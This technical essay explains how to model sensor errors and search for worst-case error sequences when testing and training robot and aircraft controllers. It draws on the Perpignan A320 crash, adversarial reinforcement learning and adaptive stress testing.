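Some causes of error shared by several sensors leave no trace in the data until they lead to a failure. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people aboard. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the flight was meant to check its systems. The A320 has three vane sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the aircraft. If that angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift. According to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed in place until the end of the flight.

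Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the vanes. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), an account by two of the bureau's investigators, explains that water got into the two sensors and froze during the cruise. The investigation report, quoted in Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, gives the frozen readings as 4.2° and 3.8°. Both readings were correct for cruising flight when the vanes froze. The aircraft's monitoring gave no warning because the two sensors had failed almost together and at nearly the same value.

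About 40 minutes later, the crew slowed down at low altitude to demonstrate the automatic protections that keep the A320 from stalling, which depend on the angle of attack. As the aircraft slowed and its nose rose to 18.6°, the two frozen vanes still indicated a cruising angle, so their error grew from almost nothing to more than ten degrees. The protections never activated, and the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays were too low.

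The third sensor, part of the standby air data system, still worked, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that it triggered the stall warning. The protections, however, followed the other two sensors, which were wrong. David and Sartorius do not say whether the flight control computers had formally rejected sensor 3.

A later incident on a closely related aircraft shows how this can happen. Two vanes on an Airbus A321 froze during a climb over northern Spain in November 2014. According to the interim report by the German accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015), the computers compare each of the three angles with their mean and reject any that is too far from it. But as long as sensors 1 and 2 pass this check, the computers use only those two in further calculations. If the A320 at Perpignan used the same logic, sensor 3 would have had no influence on the protections whether or not the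 computers rejected it.

Comparing each reading with the mean can also reject the correct sensor. If two vanes are frozen at an angle a and the third correctly reads x, the mean is (2a + x)/3. The correct reading differs from the mean by two thirds of |x − a|, and each frozen reading differs by one third. As the true angle moves away from the frozen one, the correct sensor's difference from the mean is always the first to cross the threshold. On the A321, the computers rejected sensor 3, which was the correct one.

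The A321's vanes had frozen at an angle that later became too high instead of too low. The angle at which the protection activates falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and during the climb it fell below the frozen reading. The computers then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the captain stopped it by pulling back on the stick. The crew had to keep pulling for most of an hour, until they switched off one of the two faulty data sources on advice from technicians on the ground. They landed safely. Essentially the same fault disabled a protection on one flight and triggered it wrongly on the other, depending on what the aircraft did after the vanes froze.

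The frozen vanes were only part of the cause at Perpignan. The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control after an improvised demonstration, while the blocked sensors made the protections impossible to trigger. The Airbus manual specified 14,000 feet for this check, but the crew began it at about 4,000 feet, without calling out the minimum speeds. They then waited for the protections to activate while the aircraft slowed to stall speed. When the stall warning sounded, the captain added full thrust, as pilots were trained to do. The flight control system had already trimmed the tail fully nose-up, and ten seconds after the warning it switched to a simpler mode without automatic trim. Nobody reacted to the message to trim by hand, and the captain didn't keep thrust reduced for long enough. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the pilots had no training for such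 flights, and that the investigators also listed poor coordination and possible fatigue.

### From measurements to an admissible error set

The admissible error set contains all the error sequences that a test will count as plausible. Its two basic limits are

|e_t| ≤ ε and |e_{t+1} − e_t| ≤ ε̄.

The first limits the size of the error, and the second limits its change from one step to the next. The rate limit only matters if ε̄ is less than 2ε, because the largest possible change within the size limit is 2ε, from −ε to +ε. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, every sequence that stays within ±ε is allowed, and the worst-case effect for the ringing loop is again the full 31.8. With a smaller ε̄, the error needs at least 2ε/ε̄ steps to go from −ε to +ε.

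The rate limit ε̄ depends on the length of a time step. For a sensor that can drift by 0.5° per second, ε̄ is 0.01° at 50 steps per second and 0.05° at 10. Changing the simulator's time step without rescaling ε̄ therefore changes the assumed drift rate.

Choosing ε to cover nearly all of the largest errors recorded in each run better reflects what the controller has to withstand than choosing a percentile of all readings. At 50 readings a second, an independent error would exceed a limit that covers 99.9% of readings about three times a minute.

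Jitter makes the rate limit hard to choose because it changes by a large part of its range at every step. A limit wide enough for jitter also lets the drift jump. Splitting the error into a slow part and a fast part, with separate limits for each, solves this. An altimeter might have a drift of up to 0.30 m that changes by at most 0.001 m per step, plus a jitter of up to 0.10 m with no rate limit.

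A single rate limit can be too loose, even for the slow part of the error alone. Take a Gauss–Markov drift with a time constant of 10 seconds, sampled 50 times a second. Its change over one step has a standard deviation of 0.063σ, so a limit at three standard deviations is 0.19σ. An error that rose by this much at every step would go from zero to 3σ in 16 steps, or about a third of a second. The real drift's change over that time has a standard deviation of only about 0.25σ, so such a rise would be a twelve-standard-deviation event. A second limit on the change over a longer interval rules it out. Over one second, a limit at three standard deviations is 1.3σ. The engineer can get both limits from the recordings by plotting the largest observed change against the length of the interval.

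The altimeter's drift should also be allowed to start anywhere in its range, as it would on a machine that has been running for hours. If it always starts at zero and can change by at most 0.30 m in ten minutes, it can't exceed 0.01 m in a 20-second episode, so the test would never include the errors the engineer measured.

For several sensors, the engineer has to decide which can be wrong at once. Letting all of them reach their limits independently is simple, but it includes a great many coincidences. A more realistic form is

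e_i(t) = g_i c(t) + d_i(t),

where c is a shared cause such as temperature, g_i is the measured sensitivity of sensor i to it, and d_i is that sensor's own error. The shared cause and the separate errors each get their own limits. Sensors that share a power supply, a software library or a maintenance procedure belong in a group that can fail together, even if their recorded errors have never been correlated.

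The errors should also be physically consistent. Many robots calculate a joint's speed from successive readings of its angle. In that case the error in speed is fixed by the error in angle:

e_speed(t) = (e_angle(t) − e_angle(t−1)) / Δt.

A test that chose the angle and speed errors separately could produce readings that no real encoder would send, and might reject a good controller for failing on them. If separate instruments measure angle and speed, their readings can disagree, and the test should include that. Such disagreement can also help reveal a fault. At Perpignan, one computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it from the takeoff weight and fuel consumption. The mismatch triggered a message asking the pilots to check the weight, which they didn't notice. It was one of the few signs that the angle-of-attack vanes had frozen, and it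 appeared because water in the vanes couldn't affect the second calculation.

Frozen readings need their own rule, because their error isn't a bias. If a sensor stops at the value c while the true value x_t continues to change, its error is

e_t = c − x_t.

This error can be zero when the failure begins and then grow as fast as the machine moves. Simulating it takes one line of code that holds the last reading from a chosen moment on. The choice of moment matters a great deal, as the two Airbus flights showed.

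### When the correlation time is unknown

Even good recordings often give only a range for the time constant. Assuming the longest value isn't always the most cautious choice, even though slow errors are the hardest to average out. García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel (2020), in *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure*, solve this problem for navigation systems by finding a single Gauss–Markov error that is at least as bad as every error with a time constant in that range.

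Their argument uses the error's power at each frequency ω:

S(ω) = (2σ²/τ) / (ω² + 1/τ²).

At very low frequencies this approaches 2σ²τ, which is largest for the longest time constant. At high frequencies it approaches 2σ²/(τω²), which is largest for the shortest. A substitute with time constant τ̂ and variance kσ² has to match both extremes, so it needs

kτ̂ ≥ τ_max and k/τ̂ ≥ 1/τ_min.

Multiplying the two conditions gives k² ≥ τ_max/τ_min. The smallest variance that satisfies both therefore has

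τ̂ = √(τ_min τ_max) and k = √(τ_max/τ_min).

García Crespillo and colleagues also prove that this substitute has enough power at every frequency in between. For time constants from 10 to 100 seconds, τ̂ is 31.6 seconds and k is 3.16, so the substitute's standard deviation is 1.78 times the real one. We can see why the larger variance is necessary by calculating two simple quantities for each model.

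| Assumed error | Standard deviation | Of the change over 1 s | Of a one-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 10 s | 1.00σ | 0.44σ | 0.07σ |
| τ = 100 s | 1.00σ | 0.14σ | 0.23σ |
| Substitute, τ̂ = 31.6 s | 1.78σ | 0.44σ | 0.23σ |

An engineer who assumed the error had a correlation time of 100 seconds when it was really 10 would underestimate the change in the error over one second by a factor of three, and any speed calculated from that change would be less accurate than expected. The substitute model covers both cases almost exactly, but it exaggerates the error at any single moment.

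García Crespillo and colleagues reduce this overestimate for the first minutes of operation with a model whose variance starts low and grows to the full value. When readings come much more often than the shortest time constant, the starting variance approaches 2k/(1 + k) times the real one, or 1.52 times in this example. They tested both models on a Kalman filter, a standard state estimator, that tracked a vehicle moving at constant speed. The true time constant was 50 seconds, but the filter was given only the range of possible values. Both models kept the filter's computed uncertainty above its true error, and the growing-variance model gave the tighter bound.

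The guarantee covers only linear estimators with Gauss–Markov errors, so it would hold for the ringing loop but not for a neural network. With a learned controller, it's safer to simulate several time constants across the range, including both ends, than to rely on the substitute. The guarantee also applies to the variance of the result, not its maximum, so it doesn't replace the limits ε and ε̄.

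### Are the limits arbitrary?

An engineer can make almost any controller pass or fail by choosing the limits, which is a serious objection to testing against worst-case errors. Limits that are too wide also make a controller keep a larger margin than it needs. The hovering drone's height can be off by as much as its altimeter, so it has to aim for 9 + ε to stay above 9 m. With an altimeter accurate to 0.30 m, it can aim for 9.3 m. If someone enters 1 m as a precaution, it has to aim for 10 m with the same sensor.

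Limits on ordinary errors can largely come from data. In the Gauss–Markov bound, the standard deviation grows with the fourth root of τ_max/τ_min, so a tenfold uncertainty about the time constant inflates it by 78%, and a twofold uncertainty by only 19%. Longer recordings can narrow that uncertainty and so allow a less conservative controller. The engineer can check the limits by setting them on some of the recordings and counting how often the others exceed them. If new recordings exceed a limit far more often than the old ones did, the limit is too tight or the old recordings missed some of the conditions.

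Data alone don't determine whether the limits should cover 99% or 99.99% of runs, or how to divide an error into drift and jitter. I don't think there is a neutral way to make these choices. But a test report can give the recording or physical argument behind each limit, and include results for half and twice the chosen ε. If the controller passes at ε and fails badly at 1.1ε, readers should know that the result depends on a small difference in an uncertain number.

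### Failures that are missing from the data

Measured data is least informative about rare failures. If N independent runs contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/N)^N is about 0.05. After 300 flights without a frozen vane, the rate could still be one in 100. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flights without one.

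Multiplying the failure rates of individual sensors doesn't give the rate of joint failure when the failures share a cause. If each vane froze independently on one flight in 100,000, a given pair would freeze on the same flight once in ten billion flights. That figure doesn't hold if the aircraft is rinsed without covers on the vanes, because water can get into both and freeze on the same flight.

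One alternative is to work out from the sensor's design whether it could freeze, jump, lose its signal or pick up interference. Laboratory tests can then show which of these failures are possible and how large the errors get. After the Perpignan accident, investigators sprayed a vane with water and showed that a small amount could get inside, freeze and block it. They also found a weakness in manufacturers' leak tests, in which the sensor could be mounted differently than on the aircraft. David and Sartorius don't count this weakness among the causes of the accident, but it's a good reason to test a sensor on the machine that will carry it.

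Records from a whole fleet can reveal failures that a given machine has never had. After the A321 incident, several sources gave BFU analyses of how often single vanes had stuck in earlier flights. The analyses used different methods, which BFU did not fully know, so their rates are hard to compare. Even one confirmed case, however, shows that the failure belongs in the admissible error set.

It is better to cover such failures with a separate set of errors and a weaker requirement than to raise ε for every sensor at every moment. Raising ε everywhere would make the controller too conservative in normal operation and still might not reproduce a frozen reading. The controller should do its job well under ordinary errors, but under a rare failure it may perform badly or stop, provided it stays safe.

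Software can also catch some failures before they reach the controller. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes a revision of the Airbus A330's software that monitors each vane for oscillation as well as comparing the three. A similar check for a reading that stays constant while the aircraft maneuvers could flag a frozen vane even if another had frozen at the same angle. If a machine has such a check, the admissible set should include only errors that the check misses or that occur before it reacts.

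## Searching for the worst plausible error sequence

There are far too many admissible error sequences to test each one. A robot with twelve joint sensors that report 50 times a second has 12,000 error values in a single 20-second episode. A tester therefore needs a search method that concentrates on harmful sequences, and most such methods start by modeling an opponent who controls only the sensor errors.

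### A model of false readings

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the controller's action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step has four parts:

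1. The machine is in the true state s.
2. The adversary picks a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), which normally contains only states close to s.
3. The controller receives ŝ and chooses an action a.
4. The simulator computes the next state and the reward from a and the true state s.

The adversary changes only the sensor readings, so it can do harm only through the controller's response to them. Errors in a sensor that the controller ignores have no effect.

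Zhang and colleagues give a small example with three states and two actions. Action 2 earns a point in state 1, and action 1 earns a point in states 2 and 3. A point earned at one step counts 1% less than a point earned the step before, so a controller that always acts correctly scores 100 in total. The adversary can report any state to the controller. If it reports state 2 when the machine is in state 1, and state 1 otherwise, the same controller always picks the wrong action and scores 0. A controller that chooses at random scores 50 on average with or without the adversary, because it doesn't use its readings.

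### The worst error as a learning problem

If the controller no longer changes, its worst possible score V(s) from each state satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

Here π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the controller chooses action a when it receives ŝ, p gives the probabilities of the next state s′, R is the reward, and γ is the discount, 0.99 in the example. The false state ŝ directly affects only the controller's choice of action. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for V converges to the correct values.

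The equation has the same form as an ordinary reinforcement learning task, with the adversary as the learner. The adversary's state is the true state of the machine, its action is the choice of ŝ, and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. The frozen controller is part of the adversary's environment. Standard training algorithms can therefore search for the worst error by running the controller, without needing access to its weights.

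B(s) depends only on the current state, so it can't limit how fast an error changes. Zhang and colleagues left adversaries with memory to future work, but a tester can include a rate limit by adding the current error e to the adversary's state and letting the adversary choose a change Δ, with |Δ| ≤ ε̄ and |e + Δ| ≤ ε. If the controller has memory, its contents belong in the state too. The next state then depends only on the current one and the adversary's choice, so the earlier argument still holds.

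### Random sampling and gradient attacks

Random sampling requires the least computation of any search method, and it directly estimates how often the controller fails if real errors follow the assumed distribution. However, it is a poor way to find rare failures. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure that learns to walk, Zhang and colleagues measured an average score of 5,271 with accurate readings and 5,648 with random errors. Their strongest attack, under the same limit on error size, reduced the average score to 884.

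Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, found a similar gap with pushes instead of sensor errors. They applied four standard push tests to a simulated four-legged robot, with forces of up to 100 N per axis, and saw no falls in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same force limit made the robot fall every time. They also asked 100 volunteers with a robotics background to topple the robot, using a joystick to apply pushes and false steering commands. Each volunteer had five minutes, and three of them succeeded.

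A gradient attack uses the network's derivatives, which measure how the command would change if each reading changed slightly. One version looks for the reading within B(s) that changes the command most. It takes a few evaluations of the network per step and no training, so it makes a good first test, but a large change in the command isn't necessarily harmful. If the command is proportional to the reading, errors of +ε and −ε change it equally, so the size of the change can't determine which sign to use. The sign is critical in the ringing loop from earlier, because the worst errors change sign in time with the swing.

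A better version estimates Q(s, a), the total future score if the controller takes action a now and continues normally. It then moves the false reading in small steps towards the one whose resulting action has the lowest Q:

ŝ ← ŝ − η ∇Q(s, π(ŝ)), moved back into B(s) whenever it leaves.

The step size is η. This attack takes the future into account, but Q is based on accurate readings from the next step on. So it finds errors that do harm on their own but can miss a small error that sets up a larger one later.

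### Optimizing a whole sequence

Another approach is to treat the full error sequence as one long list of numbers and adjust it to lower the score. The cross-entropy method, for example, draws a few hundred sequences, keeps the most harmful tenth, draws new ones near those, and repeats. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) mentions simulated annealing and the Nelder–Mead method as other algorithms for this kind of search. None of these methods needs a neural network for the adversary, and each produces a single sequence that an engineer can plot and replay.

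The search is difficult because each sensor needs 1,000 error values. Choosing one value per second and joining them with straight lines cuts that to 21. However, errors built this way can't follow a control loop that oscillates 2.5 times a second, so the search could miss the failure the tester is looking for. The sequence it finds is also specific to one starting position and one set of gusts, and may do little harm in another episode.

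### A learned adversary

A learned adversary is a network that chooses the next error based on the current situation, so it can react to different starting positions and gusts. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the basic training loop. The version below adds a rate limit by having the network output changes in error, as Quick and colleagues do for wind turbines.

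```
Inputs: frozen controller π, simulator,
        size limit ε and rate limit ε̄ for each sensor
Start with an adversary network ν that has random weights

repeat until the controller's average score stops falling:
    data ← empty list
    for each episode in a batch:
        reset the simulator and the memory m of π
        s ← true starting state
        e ← random starting error between −ε and +ε
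        while the episode continues:
            d ← sample from ν(s, e, m)          # one number per sensor
            Δ ← ε̄ · clip(d, −1, +1)             # rate limit
            e′ ← clip(e + Δ, −ε, +ε)            # size limit
            a ← π(true reading of s, plus e′)   # this also updates m
            s′, r ← simulator step from s with action a
            add (s, e, m, d, −r, s′, e′) to data
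            s ← s′ ;  e ← e′
    improve ν on data with a reinforcement learning algorithm

Output: ν, and the most harmful episodes with their random seeds
```

The second clip can't break the rate limit. The old error e is already within ±ε, so clipping can only bring the new error closer to it.

Quick and colleagues start every error at zero. The pseudocode uses a random start instead, to allow for drift that has already built up.

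Zhang and colleagues compared several searches on four standard simulated robots in 2021. These are the average scores over 50 episodes for controllers with ordinary training:

| Robot | Accurate readings | Random errors | Gradient attack on the command | Gradient attack on Q | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
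| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The learned adversary did the most damage on all four. Its negative scores mean the robots moved backwards, while the attack on Q mostly just stopped them. The comparison somewhat favors the attacks in the last two columns, because each column gives the lowest score from several settings. The errors could jump anywhere within their limits at each step, so we can learn little about slow drift from the table.

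With a rate limit, the difference between random and adversarial errors can be much smaller. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, altered a simulated small aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients within size and rate limits taken from flight data. Their best learned controller strayed from its path by an average of 2.29 m under random alterations and 2.77 m under adversarial ones. The adversary had trained against a different controller, so it probably missed this one's worst case. The alterations were also to the aircraft itself, not its sensors.

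A learned adversary becomes harder to train as the number of readings grows. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes a variant in which the adversary first picks a misleading direction for the controller's action, and a numerical method then finds false readings that produce it. Humanoid has 376 readings but only 17 joint commands, so picking a direction is much simpler than picking the readings themselves. The second step normally needs the controller's derivatives, which are unavailable if a supplier delivers the controller as closed software.

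### What the adversary knows and wants

Quick and colleagues give their adversary the true state, although real sensor faults aren't chosen in response to it. In a simulation without randomness and with a fixed start, this doesn't change the worst possible result, because a fixed error sequence can reproduce whatever the adversary would do in response to the state. With random gusts it does matter, because the adversary can time its errors to coincide with them. This timing is realistic if gusts also disturb the sensor; otherwise, hiding the gusts from the adversary gives a fairer test. The adversary should still receive its own current error, as in Marquis and colleagues' work, so that it can learn where its limits are.

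The adversary's reward determines what kind of problem it finds. Giving the adversary the negative of the controller's reward makes sense when that reward measures what the tester cares about, such as a wind farm's power output. It works less well when the reward combines many goals and the tester cares about one catastrophe. Shi and colleagues could not make a walking robot fall this way, but succeeded when they rewarded the adversary for causing falls. An adversary rewarded only at the moment of failure has nothing to learn from until it happens to cause one. Testers therefore often add a smaller reward for getting close to failure, such as for bringing a drone down towards a 9 m minimum height.

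Letting the adversary act less often makes its task easier because it has fewer decisions to make, but it can also hide a weakness. In the ringing loop, an adversary that can choose a new error only every 20 steps can move the machine by at most 6.4, compared with 31.8 if it acts at every step. This is because each error stays constant for a full swing, so its effects mostly cancel.

Limits on how fast the error can change should be chosen with the same care. Quick and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both let the error change by up to one tenth of its maximum per step. A step is 10 seconds for the turbines and 0.02 seconds for the walking robot, so an error can grow from zero to its maximum in 100 seconds for the turbines and 0.2 seconds for the robot. The robot's tilt error has a maximum of 3°, so it can drift at 15° per second.

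Learned adversaries tend to switch between their extreme values. Marquis and colleagues observed that nothing in the reward discouraged this. Shi and colleagues considered such jumps unrealistic, so they penalized the size of the adversary network's weights, which keeps similar situations from producing very different errors. The resulting error sequences were smoother and still made the robot fall.

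A penalty on abrupt changes makes an unsuccessful search harder to interpret, though, because the penalty may have steered the adversary away from a harmful sequence. In a linear loop where only the size of the error is limited, the worst sequence switches between the extremes. If such a sequence looks physically impossible, the admissible set is too wide, and tightening its limits is clearer than adding a penalty.

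### Looking for the most likely failure

The searches above treat all admissible sequences as equally relevant. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. Lee and colleagues write the goal as

maximize Π p(xₜ|sₜ), subject to the episode ending in failure,

where xₜ is the random disturbance at step t and p is its probability density. They turn this into a reward with three cases:

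- a large bonus if the episode ends in failure;
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it ends without one;
- log p(xₜ|sₜ) at every other step.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. With a large enough bonus, the search first looks for any failure and then for a more likely one.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, software that directs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The search varied the pilots' maneuvers, while the simulated sensors had no noise. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and concentrates on the promising branches. In 18 of 100 simulated encounters, it found a way for two aircraft to come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. The search controlled only the simulator's random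 seeds, so it needed no access to the software's internals. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later reported that deep reinforcement learning found failures with a higher probability of occurring than those found by tree search, and did so more efficiently.

The formulation assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent, but a drifting sensor's errors are correlated over time. The tester can model the error as a Gauss–Markov process, keep its current value in the simulator's state, and treat the independent random input at each step as the disturbance. Up to an additive constant, the log-likelihood of a sequence is then minus half the sum of the squared inputs, each measured in standard deviations.

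If the drift from earlier, with a time constant of 10 seconds and 50 readings a second, starts at zero and ends at 3σ after 20 seconds, its most likely path rises gradually and has a log-likelihood of about −4.6. The twelve-standard-deviation jump from earlier, which makes the whole rise in the last third of a second, has a log-likelihood of about −72, so the gradual path is about 10²⁹ times as likely.

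The most likely failure of a linear loop with independent noise has an exact formula. Its errors follow the shape of the impulse response h, whereas the worst bounded errors follow only its signs. In the ringing loop with σ = 1/3, the most likely way to produce a deviation of 6 uses no error larger than 0.46, or 1.4 standard deviations. An alarm that checks readings one at a time would miss this failure, because each reading looks ordinary and only the timing of the errors is unusual.

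In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. This bound applies to individual sequences. The total chance of failure can still be much higher, because many less likely sequences may add up. These likelihoods are also densities rather than probabilities, so the value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of Lee and colleagues' encounters is useful for ranking it against others but isn't the chance of a near collision.

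A search rewarded for choosing likely disturbances may also learn to choose only those and never reach a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, they found failures with go-explore, an algorithm that returns to promising earlier situations and explores from there. Other methods found none in the same scenarios without a hint such as the distance between car and pedestrian.

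Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method also tends to find failures that no controller could have avoided, and to find the same type of failure repeatedly. When they added knowledge of the driving task to the reward, the method found more varied failures.

Lee and colleagues filter out unavoidable failures in another way. They run two systems side by side and reward the search only when one fails and the other does not. In 2,700 encounters, keeping the ten best paths from each, they found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that the older system avoided, and 39 with the older system that ACAS X avoided. For sensor errors, the second system could be a simple hand-designed controller given the same false readings.

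### What a search can prove

A successful search proves that one admissible error sequence breaks this controller in this simulator. That refutes any claim that the controller withstands every error in the set. It doesn't show how often the failure would occur, or that the real machine would fail the same way.

Before acting on the result, the tester should replay the episode with accurate readings, in case the controller fails anyway, and then replay the original errors with a shorter simulation time step, in case the failure comes from the simulator's arithmetic. The tester can then remove the errors from one sensor at a time to see which sensors' errors matter.

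An unsuccessful search proves much less. A fixed controller provably has a worst adversary, but a trained network only approximates it, which is why Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks. They also tested a Walker2d controller trained to resist false readings. It scored 4,487 with accurate readings and 3,808 under the gradient attack on Q, their strongest attack the year before, but 2,908 under the learned adversary. Testing with only the gradient attack would have made the controller seem considerably safer than it was.

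Lee and colleagues likewise say that in the 82 encounters without a near collision, one may have been impossible or the search may have missed it. Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, but they note that it is difficult to apply to large, complex systems.

Running the search on a problem with a known answer is a useful check. In the ringing loop with both limits, the largest possible deviation is 10.7. If an adversary reaches only 7 there, its inability to make a walking robot fail is weak evidence that the robot is robust.

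### Nature is not an adversary

Sensor errors caused by ice or temperature aren't timed to do the most harm. The worst sequence for the ringing loop would almost never occur by chance, and an engineer could reasonably object to redesigning a controller to handle it.

The objection is weaker when the machine's own motion causes the error. If a swinging arm shakes its accelerometer, the error follows the swing without any coincidence. The two frozen vanes at Perpignan looked like an extraordinary coincidence until investigators found the common cause. Errors can also come from a real adversary, and Quick and colleagues cite hackers who falsify a wind farm's readings as one reason for this kind of test.

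When errors arise by chance, the likelihoods from adaptive stress testing help separate failures worth fixing from those that require an implausible series of accidents. These likelihoods are only as accurate as the error model, which has to include causes that affect several sensors at once, such as the water in the Perpignan sensors.

The search result can also be used to calculate a safety margin without probabilities. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary that knew its current force limit, then lowered the limit until the robot stayed on its feet. They compared controllers by the smallest limit that still caused a fall. The same method works for sensor errors. If a drone's altimeter is accurate to 0.30 m and the search first finds a crash at 0.75 m, the margin is the ratio of the two, 2.5. A stronger search might find a crash at 0.50 m and reduce the margin to 1.7, so 2.5 is only an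 upper estimate.

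## Training a controller to withstand these errors

Once a search has found harmful errors, an engineer can train the controller against the adversary that produced them. This takes a lot of computation and can worsen the controller's performance under ordinary conditions, so it makes sense to try simpler changes first: more realistic random errors, a penalty on sensitive commands, or a network with memory.

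### Richer random errors

The simplest change is to make the simulator's errors resemble the recordings. For sensor i, the error could be

e_i(t) = β_i + b_i(t) + g_i c(t) + η_i(t).

Here β_i and η_i are the usual bias and independent noise, b_i is a Gauss–Markov drift, and g_i c(t) is the sensor's response to a shared cause such as temperature. At each reset, the simulator draws the drift's time constant from the measured range and starts the drift at a random value. In some episodes it also freezes a reading or cuts it off. This adds only a few operations per signal per step.

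Rare failures have to happen more often in training than in reality, or they hardly affect the average score. Freezing a vane in one episode out of twenty gives the network enough examples to learn from, but it also teaches the network to rely less on a sensor that nearly always works.

Random errors still rarely form the most harmful patterns. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for simulated balls and cars that had to move fast without crossing safety boundaries. In one task, a controller trained with random noise had an average safety cost of 0.18 under random errors and 140 under an adversary with a limit on how fast its errors could change. An adversary without that limit raised the safety cost to 141, so the damage came from choosing the errors deliberately, not from their persistence. Against the rate-limited adversary, training with random noise clearly helped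 in only one of four tasks. In another, it raised the safety cost from 2.7 to 38. The comparison did not include a controller trained on random drift, which might have done better.

### Penalizing sensitivity to small changes

A controller is less vulnerable to a false reading if its command hardly changes in response. The designer can encourage this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

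κ · max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(s), π(ŝ)).

D measures the difference between the commands for the true state s and the false state ŝ, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. A few gradient steps can approximate the maximum. Another method, convex relaxation, passes the whole range of possible readings through the network layer by layer to calculate limits on the output. For example, if a neuron computes 2x − y from two readings that can each be wrong by 0.1, its output can be wrong by at most 0.3.

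Too large a penalty stops the controller from responding to real changes. On the one-legged robot Hopper, Zhang and colleagues found that the largest κ they tried lowered the score with accurate readings to 1,436, from 3,167 after ordinary training. None of the κ values they tried made the robot as resistant as their best method did.

Making a controller less sensitive may not help against drift. In the hovering drone example, a gentler controller reduces the effect of jitter but not of a constant bias. The drone still moves off target, only more slowly, and it also takes longer to recover from a gust.

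The penalty also considers each step separately, so it misses small errors that lead to a fall later. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, addressed this with a method called WocaR. It trains a second network to estimate the worst total future score:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′), averaged over the next state s′.

A(s′) is the set of commands that a false reading could cause in state s′. Convex relaxation can approximate this set. The controller then learns to prefer commands with a high worst-case score. WocaR also penalizes sensitivity more in states where a wrong command would do more harm.

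WocaR needs much less simulation because it doesn't train against a learned adversary. On the two-legged Walker2d, its worst-case score was 20% higher than that of the best earlier method, with about half the training experience and half the time. The WocaR walker lowered its body, while the earlier method's walker hopped on one leg, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the learned adversary it trained against.

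### Memory

The best controller against a fixed adversary generally depends on past readings and commands as well as the latest reading. Zhang and colleagues prove this by showing that the controller's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for decisions with hidden information. They illustrate it with a small grid containing a goal and several traps, where the adversary can report a neighboring square instead of the true one. A controller that reacts only to the current reading keeps running into a trap, while one with eight memory states gets almost the full reward.

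A controller with memory also needs suitable training. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a recurrent network trained without errors scored −886 under the strongest attack, compared with −660 for a network without memory. Its training had never required it to use its memory to detect false readings. The training errors also have to change during the episode, so that the network doesn't learn to rely on an old estimate of the bias.

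### Alternating training

Alternating training develops the controller and its adversary together. In Zhang and colleagues' version, both start as untrained networks and take turns:

1. The adversary stays fixed while the controller runs on false readings and learns to raise its score.
2. The controller stays fixed while the adversary learns to lower that score.
3. Both steps repeat, with one batch of experience each, until training ends.

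The controller has to learn from the false readings it received. Zhang and colleagues found that using the true states in training updates produced worse controllers.

The table gives the score with accurate readings, followed by the lowest score across six types of attack. Each pair of scores comes from the controller with median robustness among 21.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
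|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Sensitivity penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Memory only | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
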